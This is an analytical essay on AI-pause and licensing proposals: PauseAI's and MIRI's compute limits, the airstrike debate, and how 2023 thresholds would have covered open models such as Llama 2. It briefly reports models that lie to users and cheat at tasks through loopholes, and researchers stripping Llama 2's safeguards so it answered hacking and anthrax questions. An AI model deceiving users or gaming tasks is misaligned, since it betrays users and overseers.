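PauseAI, a campaign group that organises protests against AI development, asks for something similar with a higher limit. Its October 2024 proposal (PauseAI, 2024) called for a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety "can be guaranteed". A system counted as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. In February 2025 PauseAI (2025) replaced the last condition with an expected MMLU score above GPT-4's 86 per cent.

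Developers would also need the agency's approval for smaller training runs. PauseAI gives 1 billion parameters as an example of where this requirement might begin, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. PauseAI's outright limit on compute is ten times higher than MIRI's, but its licensing requirement could cover very small models. Developers would need approval for deployments too, though PauseAI does not explain whether this includes continuing to offer a model they had already released.

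Howard's objection that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model applies to this wording. PauseAI accepts the consequence and writes that nobody should ever train such systems if the alignment problem turns out to have no solution.

By April 2026, PauseAI had proposed that a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman system if the coalition disliked the system's instructions or values (PauseAI, 2026). The group's public demand is simpler. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 appeal for support, calls for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, with a binding treaty as the eventual aim.

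### Why the limits are so low

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. They chose it because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, and because nobody knows how far above it the danger begins. They don't claim that a model just above it would be dangerous. Governments can later raise a limit that proves too low, though they will have lost some useful AI, but they may not get the chance to lower one that proves too high.

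They also want to leave room for better algorithms. Suppose that a result takes *C* operations today, and that every year developers find ways to get it with *g* times less compute. After *t* years it takes

*C* / *g*ᵗ.

Scher and colleagues use *g* = 3, which they take from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. A result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now would then take

10²⁵ / 3⁴ = 10²⁵ / 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

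in four years. Sixteen H100s would need about twenty years for the first job and about three months for the second. A government that inspected only large data centres in the fourth year would miss it completely.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves every 5 to 14 months, which puts *g* between about 1.8 and 5.3. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that it was about 4. Over this range, the result in the example would take between 1.3 × 10²² and 9 × 10²³ FLOP after four years. A developer would need nearly all the compute MIRI's treaty allows if progress were at the slow end of the range, and would be close to needing no permission if it were at the fast end.

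Progress is also uneven. According to the same study, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold by itself, nearly two years' worth of average progress. Regulators might get no warning of the next such invention.

Lowering the limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP makes up for only about two years of progress at the threefold rate, so no one who takes the argument seriously can be satisfied with a fixed limit. Yudkowsky would keep lowering it, and the open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for a procedure to do so. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body adjust the limits but rely mainly on the research ban. PauseAI would consider limits on publishing new algorithms and even on improving chips. The argument may overstate how fast the limit would have to fall during a halt, because researchers test new algorithms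 by training models with them, and a halt would leave them less compute to do that.

Howard argued that strict limits would lead to surveillance of every computer. Scher and colleagues agree that watching home computers would be wrong, and doubt that anyone could do it. But they say that if algorithms keep improving, home computers will eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models, so governments should act while that still takes expensive chips in data centres. They also reply to the charge that a treaty would concentrate power. They think that without one, between one and ten people would control the first superintelligence, if anyone could control it. Even so, a treaty body that tracks chips and researchers could abuse what it learns.

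### Airstrikes on data centres

One sentence in the Time article has drawn more criticism than all the thresholds. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

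The question soon came up at a White House press briefing. Futurism summarised his demand as shutting AI down "by any means necessary". Many readers of the Effective Altruism Forum already shared his worry, but in a long thread under the article's title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, they disagreed about how to read it. One commenter took it as a call for governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers, and thought it rested on a crude expected-value calculation. Defenders replied that any serious treaty needs some means of enforcement, and that sanctions would come first. One pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another commenter answered that in both cases a nuclear power was attacking a country without nuclear weapons.

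The text refers to a country outside the agreement, which doesn't fit some defenders' reading of "rogue" as a terrorist group or a reckless company. The critics were right that he would use force against states that had never signed the agreement. But he did not call for a nuclear strike, or for any attack before an agreement existed, so people who say he wanted to bomb data centres straight away are wrong.

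Yudkowsky answered in an addendum to the article that politics rests on force, that any effective treaty may end in violence against those who defy it, and that its supporters ought to admit this. This is a fair point about treaties in general, but it doesn't settle whether this one would be worth a war. MIRI also believes that the public responds better to blunt statements, according to a book review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, though more cautious safety advocates believe the opposite.

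The MIRI treaty turns the idea into a procedure. Except in emergencies, a state would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, but it would have to name its targets publicly and state what would make it stop. The executive council would review the action afterwards, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

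That promise would not bind a country outside the treaty, and the strikes would most likely hit such a country. Members could also be a problem, because the council needs consensus to order a surprise inspection or to find that a member has broken the rules. The United States and China could therefore each block a finding against itself. If either cheated, there would be little protection beyond the other's spies and willingness to attack.

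### Is a halt the moderate response?

Scher and colleagues think that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that governments already take stringent measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Their main example is nuclear safety. A regulator who thought a reactor had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would not let it run on the condition that its owner filed safety reports. By that standard, a halt is consistent with how states treat other dangers, and allowing the AI race to continue is the extreme policy.

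Whether this works depends on the probability. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone if there is no halt, and let *e* be the share of that risk that a halt would remove. Population (*N*), years of delay (*T*) and lives saved by AI each year (*L*) are as before. Let *w* be the added chance of a war over enforcement, and *D* the number of people such a war would kill. The halt saves more lives than it costs if

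*p* × *e* × *N* > *T* × *L* + *w* × *D*.

Suppose a twenty-year halt removes half the risk and, again, that AI would save 6 million lives a year. During the delay, 120 million people die whom AI would have saved. If *p* is 1 per cent, the halt saves only 40 million lives on average, so it is a mistake even if it never leads to a war. If *p* is 10 per cent, it saves 400 million, and would be justified even if it raised the chance of a war killing 4 billion people by as much as 7 percentage points. If *p* is 99 per cent, that figure rises to 96 points.

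Different estimates of the risk explain much of the disagreement over the airstrikes. One critic in the forum thread wrote that the plan makes sense for someone who puts the risk above 99 per cent, as he believed Yudkowsky did, but is "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20 per cent. Both sides may be reasoning correctly from their own estimates.

The result also depends on how much good AI would do. If it would prevent all 60 million deaths a year, a twenty-year halt would result in 1.2 billion deaths. At a 10 per cent risk of extinction, a halt that removed the whole danger would save an expected 800 million lives. So calling a 10 per cent risk unacceptable is not a complete argument, since an alternative with a lower risk of extinction may still result in more deaths. Scher and colleagues can reply that extinction is worse than the same number of deaths spread over time, because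 nobody would be left to recover from it and no later generations would be born.

### Small chances of enormous harm

Counting later generations makes the case for a halt much stronger, perhaps too strong. Suppose that a thousand trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Halving a one-in-a-million risk of extinction then saves 500 million lives on average, which is enough to justify the twenty-year halt. The same method could justify banning almost any technology, as long as someone could imagine a way for it to cause extinction. Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to harm an astronomical number of people if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can always name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet look like the right choice.

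The Pascal's mugging objection is sound against anyone who would defend a halt on a one-in-a-million risk. At those odds, it is about as believable that a halt would itself lead to extinction, for example by leaving humanity without the AI that would have stopped a pandemic, and nobody can say which tiny probability is larger. But a 10 per cent risk is not tiny. People reasonably insure their houses against fires that are far less likely.

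It therefore matters whether the estimate is credible. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents must have given a lower figure. Scher and colleagues also quote Bengio's 20 per cent and Amodei's 10 to 25, but both men were talking about catastrophe in general, which might not kill everyone. These are guesses by informed people, with no record of past cases to check them against. They are good enough to show that the risk is greater than one in a million, but not to show whether it is 10 per cent, which would make a halt worthwhile in the example above, or 2 per cent, which would not.

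Amodei's case also shows that a high estimate doesn't automatically lead to support for a halt, since he still runs Anthropic. A halt has to be better than the best alternative, whether that is licensing, better defences or slower development under supervision. On LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, a commenter on the treaty's announcement expected AI to go very badly by default but still thought a halt of this kind required a very strong belief that current plans are doomed.

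Scher and colleagues believe this. They argue that licensing won't help because regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence either. Some AI companies hope AI systems will do the alignment research, but early systems may not be good enough at it, and more capable ones may be dangerous before the work is finished. These are good reasons to doubt the alternatives, but weaker reasons to think that a treaty requiring decades of cooperation between the United States and China is more likely to succeed.

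### An extraordinary claim

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the libertarian magazine Reason. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Chilson, 2026), he calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and says that it offers a "daisy chain" of thought experiments instead. If he is right, the measures Yudkowsky and Soares want are extreme even if they follow from its thesis, because governments would be imposing them on the basis of thought experiments.

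Chilson writes that, in the authors' view, AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines. They could reply that this misstates their view, since the book's title begins with "If" and a treaty to prevent superintelligence would be pointless if nobody could prevent it.

Supporters of a halt could also point to behaviour that researchers have already observed. Scher and colleagues mention models that lie to their users and models that cheat at tasks by exploiting loopholes, although their developers tried to train them not to. Users can still trick frontier models into producing answers that the companies want to prevent. These cases show that developers can't yet reliably get the behaviour they want, which is the premise the argument for a halt depends on most. They don't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

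A third reply is that the case for the treaty doesn't need the prediction of certain death that Chilson attacks. Scher and colleagues argue mostly from a 10 per cent chance. Kraus says the book's case rests on unsettled questions, which support a 10 per cent risk better than a certainty. This reply is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who told their readers that everyone dies and would have to defend the treaty on an estimate far below their own. At that estimate, the chance of a war over enforcement and the merits of less drastic plans count for much more.

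## Proposals that would have covered models already in use

MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, but dozens of those models took more compute to train than the treaty would allow for a new one. Open-source developers had complained about such limits since 2023. Safety advocates usually answered that they wanted to restrict a handful of future systems, and that nobody had tried to ban the models people were already downloading. In January 2024 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn called this answer false in an essay that listed proposals contradicting it.

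1a3orn, who posts on LessWrong, thinks open-weight models are increasingly vital to safety research. Researchers need a model's weights to look inside it, or to change it and see what happens.

The essay claims that many safety organisations or individuals had advocated bans that would have "criminalized" publishing models already available in January 2024, and that even more wanted to hold open models at roughly the level they had reached. Whether these claims are accurate depends on which models the proposed limits covered, what a developer over the limit would have had to do, and whether the rule applied to models already published.

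### The models

Most of the argument concerned Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained each on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), the smallest took

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 0.84 × 10²³ FLOP.

The other two took about 1.6 × 10²³ and 8.4 × 10²³. Falcon 180B, which a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released that September, is larger and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.8 × 10²⁴. For comparison, the table adds two open-weight Qwen3 models, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025. Most of the MMLU scores are the developers' own.

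| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 0.84 × 10²³ | 45% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 55% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68.9% |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | about 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 73% |
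| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion (22 billion active) | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 87.8% |

Qwen3-4B runs on an ordinary laptop. Training it took about as much compute as training the largest Llama 2. It scores higher than that model with a seventeenth of the parameters.

### The Center for AI Safety's filing

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American federal agency, asked for public comments on AI accountability. The Center for AI Safety replied with proposed rules for "powerful AI systems". A system would count as powerful if it passed the threshold on any one of several measures. The filing's example thresholds were 10²³ FLOP of training compute, 80 billion parameters and a score of 70 per cent on MMLU.

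1a3orn points out that Llama 2 crosses the first of these. The two larger versions do, but the smallest falls 16 per cent short. The Center for AI Safety also wanted to update the compute figure as algorithms improved, which in practice means lowering it. If the figure had fallen by a factor of three each year, the rate MIRI assumes, it would have covered the smallest Llama 2 within about two months.

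The Center for AI Safety described 10²³ FLOP as roughly the compute needed to train GPT-3, which actually took about three times as much. A limit set at that higher figure would still have covered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, but not the 13-billion-parameter version.

The agency's deadline for comments was in June 2023, a month before Llama 2 came out, so the filing can't have been aimed at that model. But the core of the charge is still correct for this filing because of an earlier model, BLOOM, which 1a3orn does not use as an example. An international group of researchers published BLOOM in July 2022. It had 176 billion parameters and took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which put it over both the parameter limit and the compute limit, and by the deadline anyone had been able to download it for nearly a year.

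It is less clear that the filing amounted to a ban. 1a3orn writes that the requirements for powerful systems would "effectively ban" open-sourcing them, but the essay doesn't list the requirements or explain which of them an open-weight developer could not meet. It also doesn't quote anything that would have required a developer to withdraw a published model. 1a3orn argues that the rule would have prevented the release of Llama 2, along with thousands of fine-tuned versions and a great deal of safety research.

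The Center for AI Safety told the agency that its proposals would "only regulate a small fraction of the overall AI development ecosystem". This was true if AI development includes systems such as spam filters and weather models, but it did little to reassure people working with large language models.

### How the Center for AI Policy chose 70 per cent

The Center for AI Policy, a separate organisation despite the similar name, wanted Congress to create a federal authority that would license frontier AI and monitor hardware. It also wanted strict liability for severe harms, which makes a developer pay even if no one proves negligence. The Center for AI Policy (2023) announced itself on LessWrong that August, and commenters soon began discussing its definition of frontier AI.

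A model would have needed a licence if it passed any one of several limits, including a score of 70 per cent on MMLU, 1 trillion training tokens, a training cost and a number of parameters. A commenter called Bleys gave the parameter limit as 80 billion, while Thomas Larsen, the organisation's executive director, gave it as 70 billion. 1a3orn asked how the organisation had arrived at the 70 per cent MMLU limit.

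Larsen replied that Llama 2 was the best open model and scored 68.9 per cent. Regulating anything weaker seemed relatively unimportant to him, because anyone who wanted a weaker model could use Llama 2. He thought models above that level might plausibly be "bootstrapped into something dangerous", so the organisation had set the limit just above Llama 2's score. He did not claim that danger began at 70 per cent, and he thought that probably no current model could cause a catastrophe, but that the law needed a definition wide enough to include any model that might.

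The first half of this is a good argument, because a rule against publishing a model achieves little if people can already download a better one. But Bleys answered that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70 per cent and were "laughably far from threats". By Larsen's reasoning, the limit was therefore out of date when he defended it. The gap between 68.9 and 70 per cent is fewer than 180 of the test's nearly 16,000 questions, and a hobbyist could close it. Larsen accepted that better open models would probably appear before any law passed, and said the limit could then go up.

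He also didn't want the limit to go up too readily. He expected that if governments ever tried to halt AI worldwide, one route to dangerous AI would be to build on the best open model available, so he was "hesitant to give up the government's ability" to stop that model from improving. This supports 1a3orn's second claim almost exactly, because the limit was meant to let a regulator hold open models near the level they had already reached.

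### Who would have needed a licence

The limit on training data would have covered far more models than the MMLU limit. A commenter noted that Meta had trained every Llama model on more than a trillion tokens, except the two smallest of the first generation. Another listed MPT, Falcon, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder as recent models trained on a trillion tokens or more. Even the smallest Llama 2 model would have needed a licence under this limit, although its training compute was below the Center for AI Safety's limit.

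One critic searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, found 3,276 results for "Llama-2", and concluded that each would need government review. The critic also claimed that the image generator Stable Diffusion was within a factor of ten of the limit. The critic's own figures (2 billion captioned images with just under 20 tokens per caption) give fewer than 40 billion tokens, about one twenty-fifth of the limit, but the point about Llama does not depend on this exaggeration.

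The Center for AI Policy had been saying that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Under criticism, it rewrote a sentence about who would be affected to say that only a few laboratories "and people working with their models" would be regulated at present. It explained that most AI development uses small systems, such as those that classify images or forecast the weather.

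A critic credited the organisation for the change but thought it did not go far enough. People had downloaded the most popular Llama 2 weights more than 500,000 times, and about 2,000 of the 15,000 AI papers posted that year on a large preprint server seemed to be about language models. By that paper count, about 13 per cent of AI research would be affected. The organisation could cite this figure to show that the vast majority of research would be unaffected, while the critic could reply that 13 per cent still meant thousands of people. But the words "people working with their models" cover nearly everyone who had reason to read the announcement.

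### What Larsen gave up

Larsen made several concessions, which he described as his personal opinions. He dropped the limit on training data. He said the organisation would probably move to a tiered system, in which developers in the lower tiers would file reports but need no licence, and he mentioned a fast-track exemption for models that clearly posed no danger. Most importantly for 1a3orn's charge, he promised to exempt existing open models, which he agreed could not be put "back in the box".

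So the Center for AI Policy's proposal would not have covered Llama 2, at least after this reply. 1a3orn's essay accurately says that the rules "initially proposed" would have put Llama 2 under a new agency, but it doesn't mention the promised exemption.

The exemption would have let people keep using Llama 2 as it was, but in many cases they would have needed permission to improve it. If someone had fine-tuned it until it scored 71 per cent, the result would have been a model that did not exist when the law passed, so the exemption would not have covered it. This made the exemption narrower than it sounds, because people mainly use open models to make new ones. Larsen said that development "on top of models produced by the labs" would be affected, and that he wanted to prevent open models from advancing beyond the current frontier.

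One commenter in the thread asked what was so crazy about needing a licence to fine-tune Llama 2. A critic replied that nobody could enforce such a rule without universal surveillance. Another said that a government damages its credibility when it passes laws and fails to enforce them. Someone also raised the American constitutional rule against prior restraint, which limits the government's power to stop speech before it happens.

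### Why a supporter thought the limit had to be low

One commenter thought that a rule like this had to cover a lot of people because algorithms keep improving, a reason MIRI also gives. In the commenter's example, a dangerous model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP with the algorithms of 2023 would take only 10²⁴ ten years later if efficiency doubled every year. The commenter expected the proposal to affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years and told the organisation to say so openly.

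If this is right, the law could never have kept its promise to leave nearly everyone alone and still served its purpose, because a limit high enough to spare hobbyists stops protecting anyone once a hobbyist can build the dangerous model. But the argument depends on the assumed danger point, and nobody knows where that is. If it were 10³⁰ FLOP, the same limit of 10²⁴ would be low enough for twenty years.

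Bleys suggested setting the limit as a percentage of the best model's performance and having an agency revise it every year. This rule would always apply to the leading companies and exempt everyone else, so it answers the complaint about Llama 2. But the limit would rise as the best models improved, so a model that needed a licence one year might not need one two years later, even though it would be no less dangerous.

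1a3orn worried about what would happen if the agency had to approve thousands of harmless models. It might examine each one and become so hated that politicians abolished it, or it might approve them with little scrutiny. It might even do both, as 1a3orn thinks the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. 1a3orn also argued that restrictions could make AI more dangerous. If language models are among the safest ways to build AI systems that act on their own, banning them could leave the world without their help when developers turn to riskier designs.

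That last argument would justify publishing some capable models, but it has little bearing on who should have the weights of the most capable one. The objection about the agency's workload is harder to answer. Larsen's fast track would solve that problem only if officials could tell quickly which models were harmless, but his own reason for a wide definition was that nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

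### From a licence to a ban on open release

By October 2023 the organisation was describing its proposal more carefully. In the Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), submitted to a committee that advises the president, Larsen proposed requiring companies to get a licence before they "develop or deploy a new frontier AI model". The word "new" is consistent with his promise to leave existing models alone. The regulator would grant a licence if the company's safety and security measures were adequate, and could pause a dangerous project in an emergency.

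The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), a response to two senators' plan for AI legislation, shows how this would have worked for open models. Officials deciding on a licence would consider which parts of the model the developer intended to share, with whom, and how it would prevent unauthorised access. The document does not forbid publishing weights, but a developer who planned to publish them would struggle to satisfy officials about unauthorised access, since everyone has access after publication.

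The same document's liability rules would also have discouraged open release. If an AI system caused more than $100 million of damage, its developer would be liable even if nobody could show negligence. The organisation also wanted joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full amount from any of the parties responsible. Its example was a malicious user with no money, whose victims could sue the original developer instead. Publishing a model would remain legal, but the publisher could have to pay for damage that strangers did with it. 1a3orn also complains of such plans, which don't depend on any compute threshold.

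According to 1a3orn's essay, the Center for AI Policy gave new thresholds in a later interview, under which models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or scoring above 85 per cent on MMLU, would be "high risk" and nobody would be allowed to open-source them. If that report is right, "ban" is an accurate word for the proposal. No version of Llama 2 comes near either threshold. Falcon 180B exceeds the compute threshold by about a quarter, but its developer is in the United Arab Emirates, and 1a3orn admits that an American law might not have applied to it.

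The score of 85 per cent was just below GPT-4's, so 1a3orn called the plan an attempt to hold open models "permanently" beneath GPT-4. This overstates the plan, because the organisation wanted a regulator to adjust the limits as it learned more. But no open model had reached 85 per cent in January 2024, and 1a3orn reasonably expected one to do so within the year. By that month the organisation had replaced limits that covered existing models with one just above nearly all of them.

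1a3orn also couldn't see why a score on a general-knowledge test should measure danger. METR's *pre frontier safety framework*, a template for developers whose models lag behind the best, uses such scores more modestly. It treats low scores on several tests as evidence that a model is too weak to need closer examination. Its reference scores for MMLU are 85.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 91.8 per cent for o1. Inferring that a model can't do much harm because it fails a general test is safer than inferring that it can because it passes.

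### The Future Society's "Type 2" models

The Future Society is a think tank that advises the European Union and the United States. Its policy paper *Heavy is the head that wears the crown* divided general-purpose AI into classes. A model belonged to Type 2 if it took between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or scored between 68 and 88 per cent on MMLU. The largest Llama 2 model meets both criteria, though its MMLU score is less than one point above the minimum.

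This is 1a3orn's best example, because the essay quotes the duties as well as the limits. The provider of a Type 2 model would have to be able to "retract already deployed models", monitor the model's behaviour continuously and report anomalies. The maker of an open-weight model can do none of this once the weights are public, so The Future Society's requirements would effectively ban open-weight Type 2 models.

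Another duty was "Absolute Trustworthiness", which 1a3orn takes to mean that a model must be incapable of doing anything bad. If that is right, the duty is open to Howard's objection that nobody can guarantee this of any general-purpose tool. Closed models would also fail the requirement.

The Future Society also called Meta's release of Llama a "particularly egregious case of misuse". It used the word "abusive" for a standard clause in open-source licences, which says the software comes with no promise that it is fit for any purpose. But the passages 1a3orn quotes don't show whether the duties would apply to models released before the law. If they did, Meta would have been in breach as soon as the law took effect, with no way to comply.

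### The limits compared

The next table applies each limit to the six models. A model is covered if it passes any one limit. The table includes the PauseAI and MIRI proposals described earlier, which were even more demanding in some respects. It also includes the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, whose "medium-concern" tier started at 10²⁴ FLOP, which the commentary *RTFB* considered too low. The table leaves out the bill's training-cost test.

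| Proposal | Limits | Open models over a limit | Consequence for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | 10²³ FLOP, 80 billion parameters, 70% on MMLU | All except Llama 2 7B | Safety requirements, which 1a3orn calls a ban in effect |
| Center for AI Policy, August 2023 | 1 trillion tokens, 70 or 80 billion parameters, 70% on MMLU | All six | Licence |
| The same, after Larsen dropped the token limit | 70 or 80 billion parameters, 70% on MMLU | Falcon 180B and both Qwen3 models | Licence |
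| Center for AI Policy, later interview | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 85% on MMLU | Falcon 180B, Qwen3-235B | No open release, according to 1a3orn |
| The Future Society, Type 2 | 10²³ FLOP, 68% on MMLU | All except Llama 2 7B | Ability to withdraw the model |
| Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill | 10²⁴ FLOP | Falcon 180B, Qwen3-235B | Medium-concern tier |
| PauseAI, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² parameters, 86% on MMLU | Qwen3-235B | Ban unless safety is guaranteed; approval for smaller models |
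| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP | Falcon 180B, Qwen3-235B | Ban on training; inspection of runs above 10²² FLOP |

Several of these limits are outdated. Qwen3-4B has few parameters, but it exceeds the Center for AI Safety's compute limit, the Center for AI Policy's original limit on training data, and both organisations' limit of 70 per cent on MMLU. A regulator enforcing either proposal today would have to regulate models that run on a laptop. Supporters of a falling limit might reply that this is what they feared, but they would need to show that a model like Qwen3-4B is dangerous.

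Governments at the time chose much higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the Center for AI Safety's figure, and Biden's executive order used 10²⁶. IEEE Spectrum observed that few existing models met these thresholds, and saw them as a good-faith effort to focus on future models with unknown abilities. It still thought they could discourage open development, because a model above the European threshold loses the Act's exemptions for open-source developers.

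### Is "criminalize" the right word?

The word "criminalise" is not literally accurate, because none of the passages that 1a3orn quotes mentions a criminal penalty. The Center for AI Policy asked for licences and civil damages. Many people use the word more loosely to mean making something illegal, and in that sense it fits some proposals much better than others.

If 1a3orn reports the interview correctly, the word fits the Center for AI Policy's later plan, under which nobody could lawfully have published a model above the limit. It nearly fits the duties The Future Society proposed, because a developer of open-weight models could not have obeyed them. Whether it fits the Center for AI Safety's filing depends on 1a3orn's judgement about the requirements, which 1a3orn does not explain. The Center for AI Policy's first proposal would have made it illegal to publish a covered model without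 a licence, and its critics could only guess how often the authority would have refused one.

"Currently extant" is also ambiguous. 1a3orn mostly means that Llama 2 could not have been released if these rules had been in force a year earlier. A reader might easily think that the organisations wanted to outlaw copies already on people's computers, which Larsen explicitly said he did not want. The clearest example on 1a3orn's list of a proposal that would have covered existing models comes from StopAI, a small campaign. According to the essay, it wanted to eliminate all AI trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, whether open or closed, which would have included GPT-3.

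Other entries on the list are remarks rather than proposals. Jeffrey Ladish, who heads a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, had called for government action to prevent the release of "a LLaMA 2". He thought the model was more likely to cause over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. The chief executive of SaferAI, another safety organisation, said he was fine with open models up to about the level of the first Llama. Both men plainly wanted a stricter policy than the existing one, but neither specified in these remarks what a law would have contained.

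1a3orn also accuses safety organisations of sending their plans to officials and being slow to tell the public. The Center for AI Policy doesn't fit this description. It announced itself on a public forum, answered hostile questions there, and published on its website the comment it submitted to the president's advisers.

With those corrections, the essay is right about the main point. In 2023, at least three organisations trying to influence legislation proposed limits that would have covered open models people were using or would be using within weeks, so the reply that nobody had attempted this was wrong. A safety advocate could truthfully have said that the proposals were early drafts, that one organisation quickly promised to exempt existing models, and that no government adopted the proposed limits.

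### What the organisations want now

The Center for AI Policy, which no longer exists, published its last major proposal, a model bill, in April 2025. The Center for AI Policy (2025) said the bill would exempt makers of narrow AI and developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 2 model took about 1.7 million hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost $3.4 million, about 1/300 of the exemption threshold.

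The summary doesn't make clear whether the billion dollars refers to one model or to everything a developer trains, which would matter for a company as large as Meta. But it says the bill applies only to the largest general-purpose systems, so the limit is more likely per model. In that case, none of the models in the tables would have come near it.

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) would still have required developers of the systems that remained covered to get an independent audit before they could receive a permit to deploy. It lists hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability and emergency powers among the bill's other policies, much as in 2023. The main difference from 2023 was the number of people affected.

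The organisation ran out of support soon afterwards. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77*, a newsletter from its last normal week of work, reports that a staff member had just finished estimating what the bill would cost government and industry. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* blames the closure partly on hiring mistakes and partly on funders, who it says prefer research to advocacy and hold advocates to an unreasonably high standard.

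By 2024, the Center for AI Safety was supporting a much higher threshold. Its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 in California, which set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times the figure in the 2023 filing. The Future Society's proposed classes did not become law in Europe, and the AI Act's threshold falls in the middle of the proposed Type 2 range.

Safety advocates now seem less interested in open models than 1a3orn feared. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, says that most safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral" about them, though its author admits to not knowing the whole field. A few have proposed policies that open models could not survive, but describe this as collateral damage. Whether the effect is intended matters for judging their motives, but not to a developer who has to stop publishing. The author, also neutral, expects open weights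 to be unsustainable in the long run but does not think a ban now would be worth the political effort.

Other researchers would drop the single numerical limit. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, with a risk assessment determining how freely a developer may release a model. This would address the complaint about Llama 2, since a developer could publish a harmless model whatever its score on a general-knowledge test. But someone has to decide what counts as harmless, and the paper found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

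PauseAI and MIRI still want limits below the level of models already in use. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that a limit set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". Admitting this potential loss is a more honest way to defend a low limit than telling officials that hardly anyone would notice it, as the Center for AI Safety did in 2023.

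## What followed the release of models above the proposed limits

No law stopped Meta from releasing Llama 2 in July 2023, and developers have since published the weights of models well above the limits that safety organisations proposed that year. So it is possible to compare what people feared with what happened, though nobody keeps a record of what users do with a model on their own computers.

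### Ladish's forecast

Jeffrey Ladish, who wanted government to stop the release of Llama 2, had helped build Anthropic's security team and now directs Palisade Research, which studies how AI could help attackers. He was already worried in March 2023, when someone leaked the original LLaMA online a week after Meta began offering it to researchers. The Verge Today quotes him predicting "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". He also called the open release of such models "a terrible idea".

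Ladish's forecast for Llama 2 is known from a paraphrase by 1a3orn, whose essay Ben's Bites (2024) reproduced. Ladish reportedly thought the model was more likely to cause over $1 billion of damage than under $1 million. This leaves out everything in between. Someone who gave a 10 per cent chance to damage above $1 billion, 5 per cent to damage below $1 million and 85 per cent to the range between them would agree with it. So proof that Llama 2 had caused $50 million of damage wouldn't refute the forecast. It is also unclear whether he meant all the damage people did with the model, or only the damage they couldn't have done without it.

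Neither Ladish nor anyone else seems to have since published an assessment of what followed. The closest is an April 2024 podcast interview, *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (Filan, 2024). By then Ladish and his colleagues had removed the safeguards from Llama 2 for no more than a few hundred dollars. The altered model would answer questions about hacking, harassment or making anthrax, but Ladish said it was "just not that smart", so it was not much help for a lot of things. He also agreed that the right test is marginal harm, so a model makes no important difference if a criminal can find the same information on Google in five seconds.

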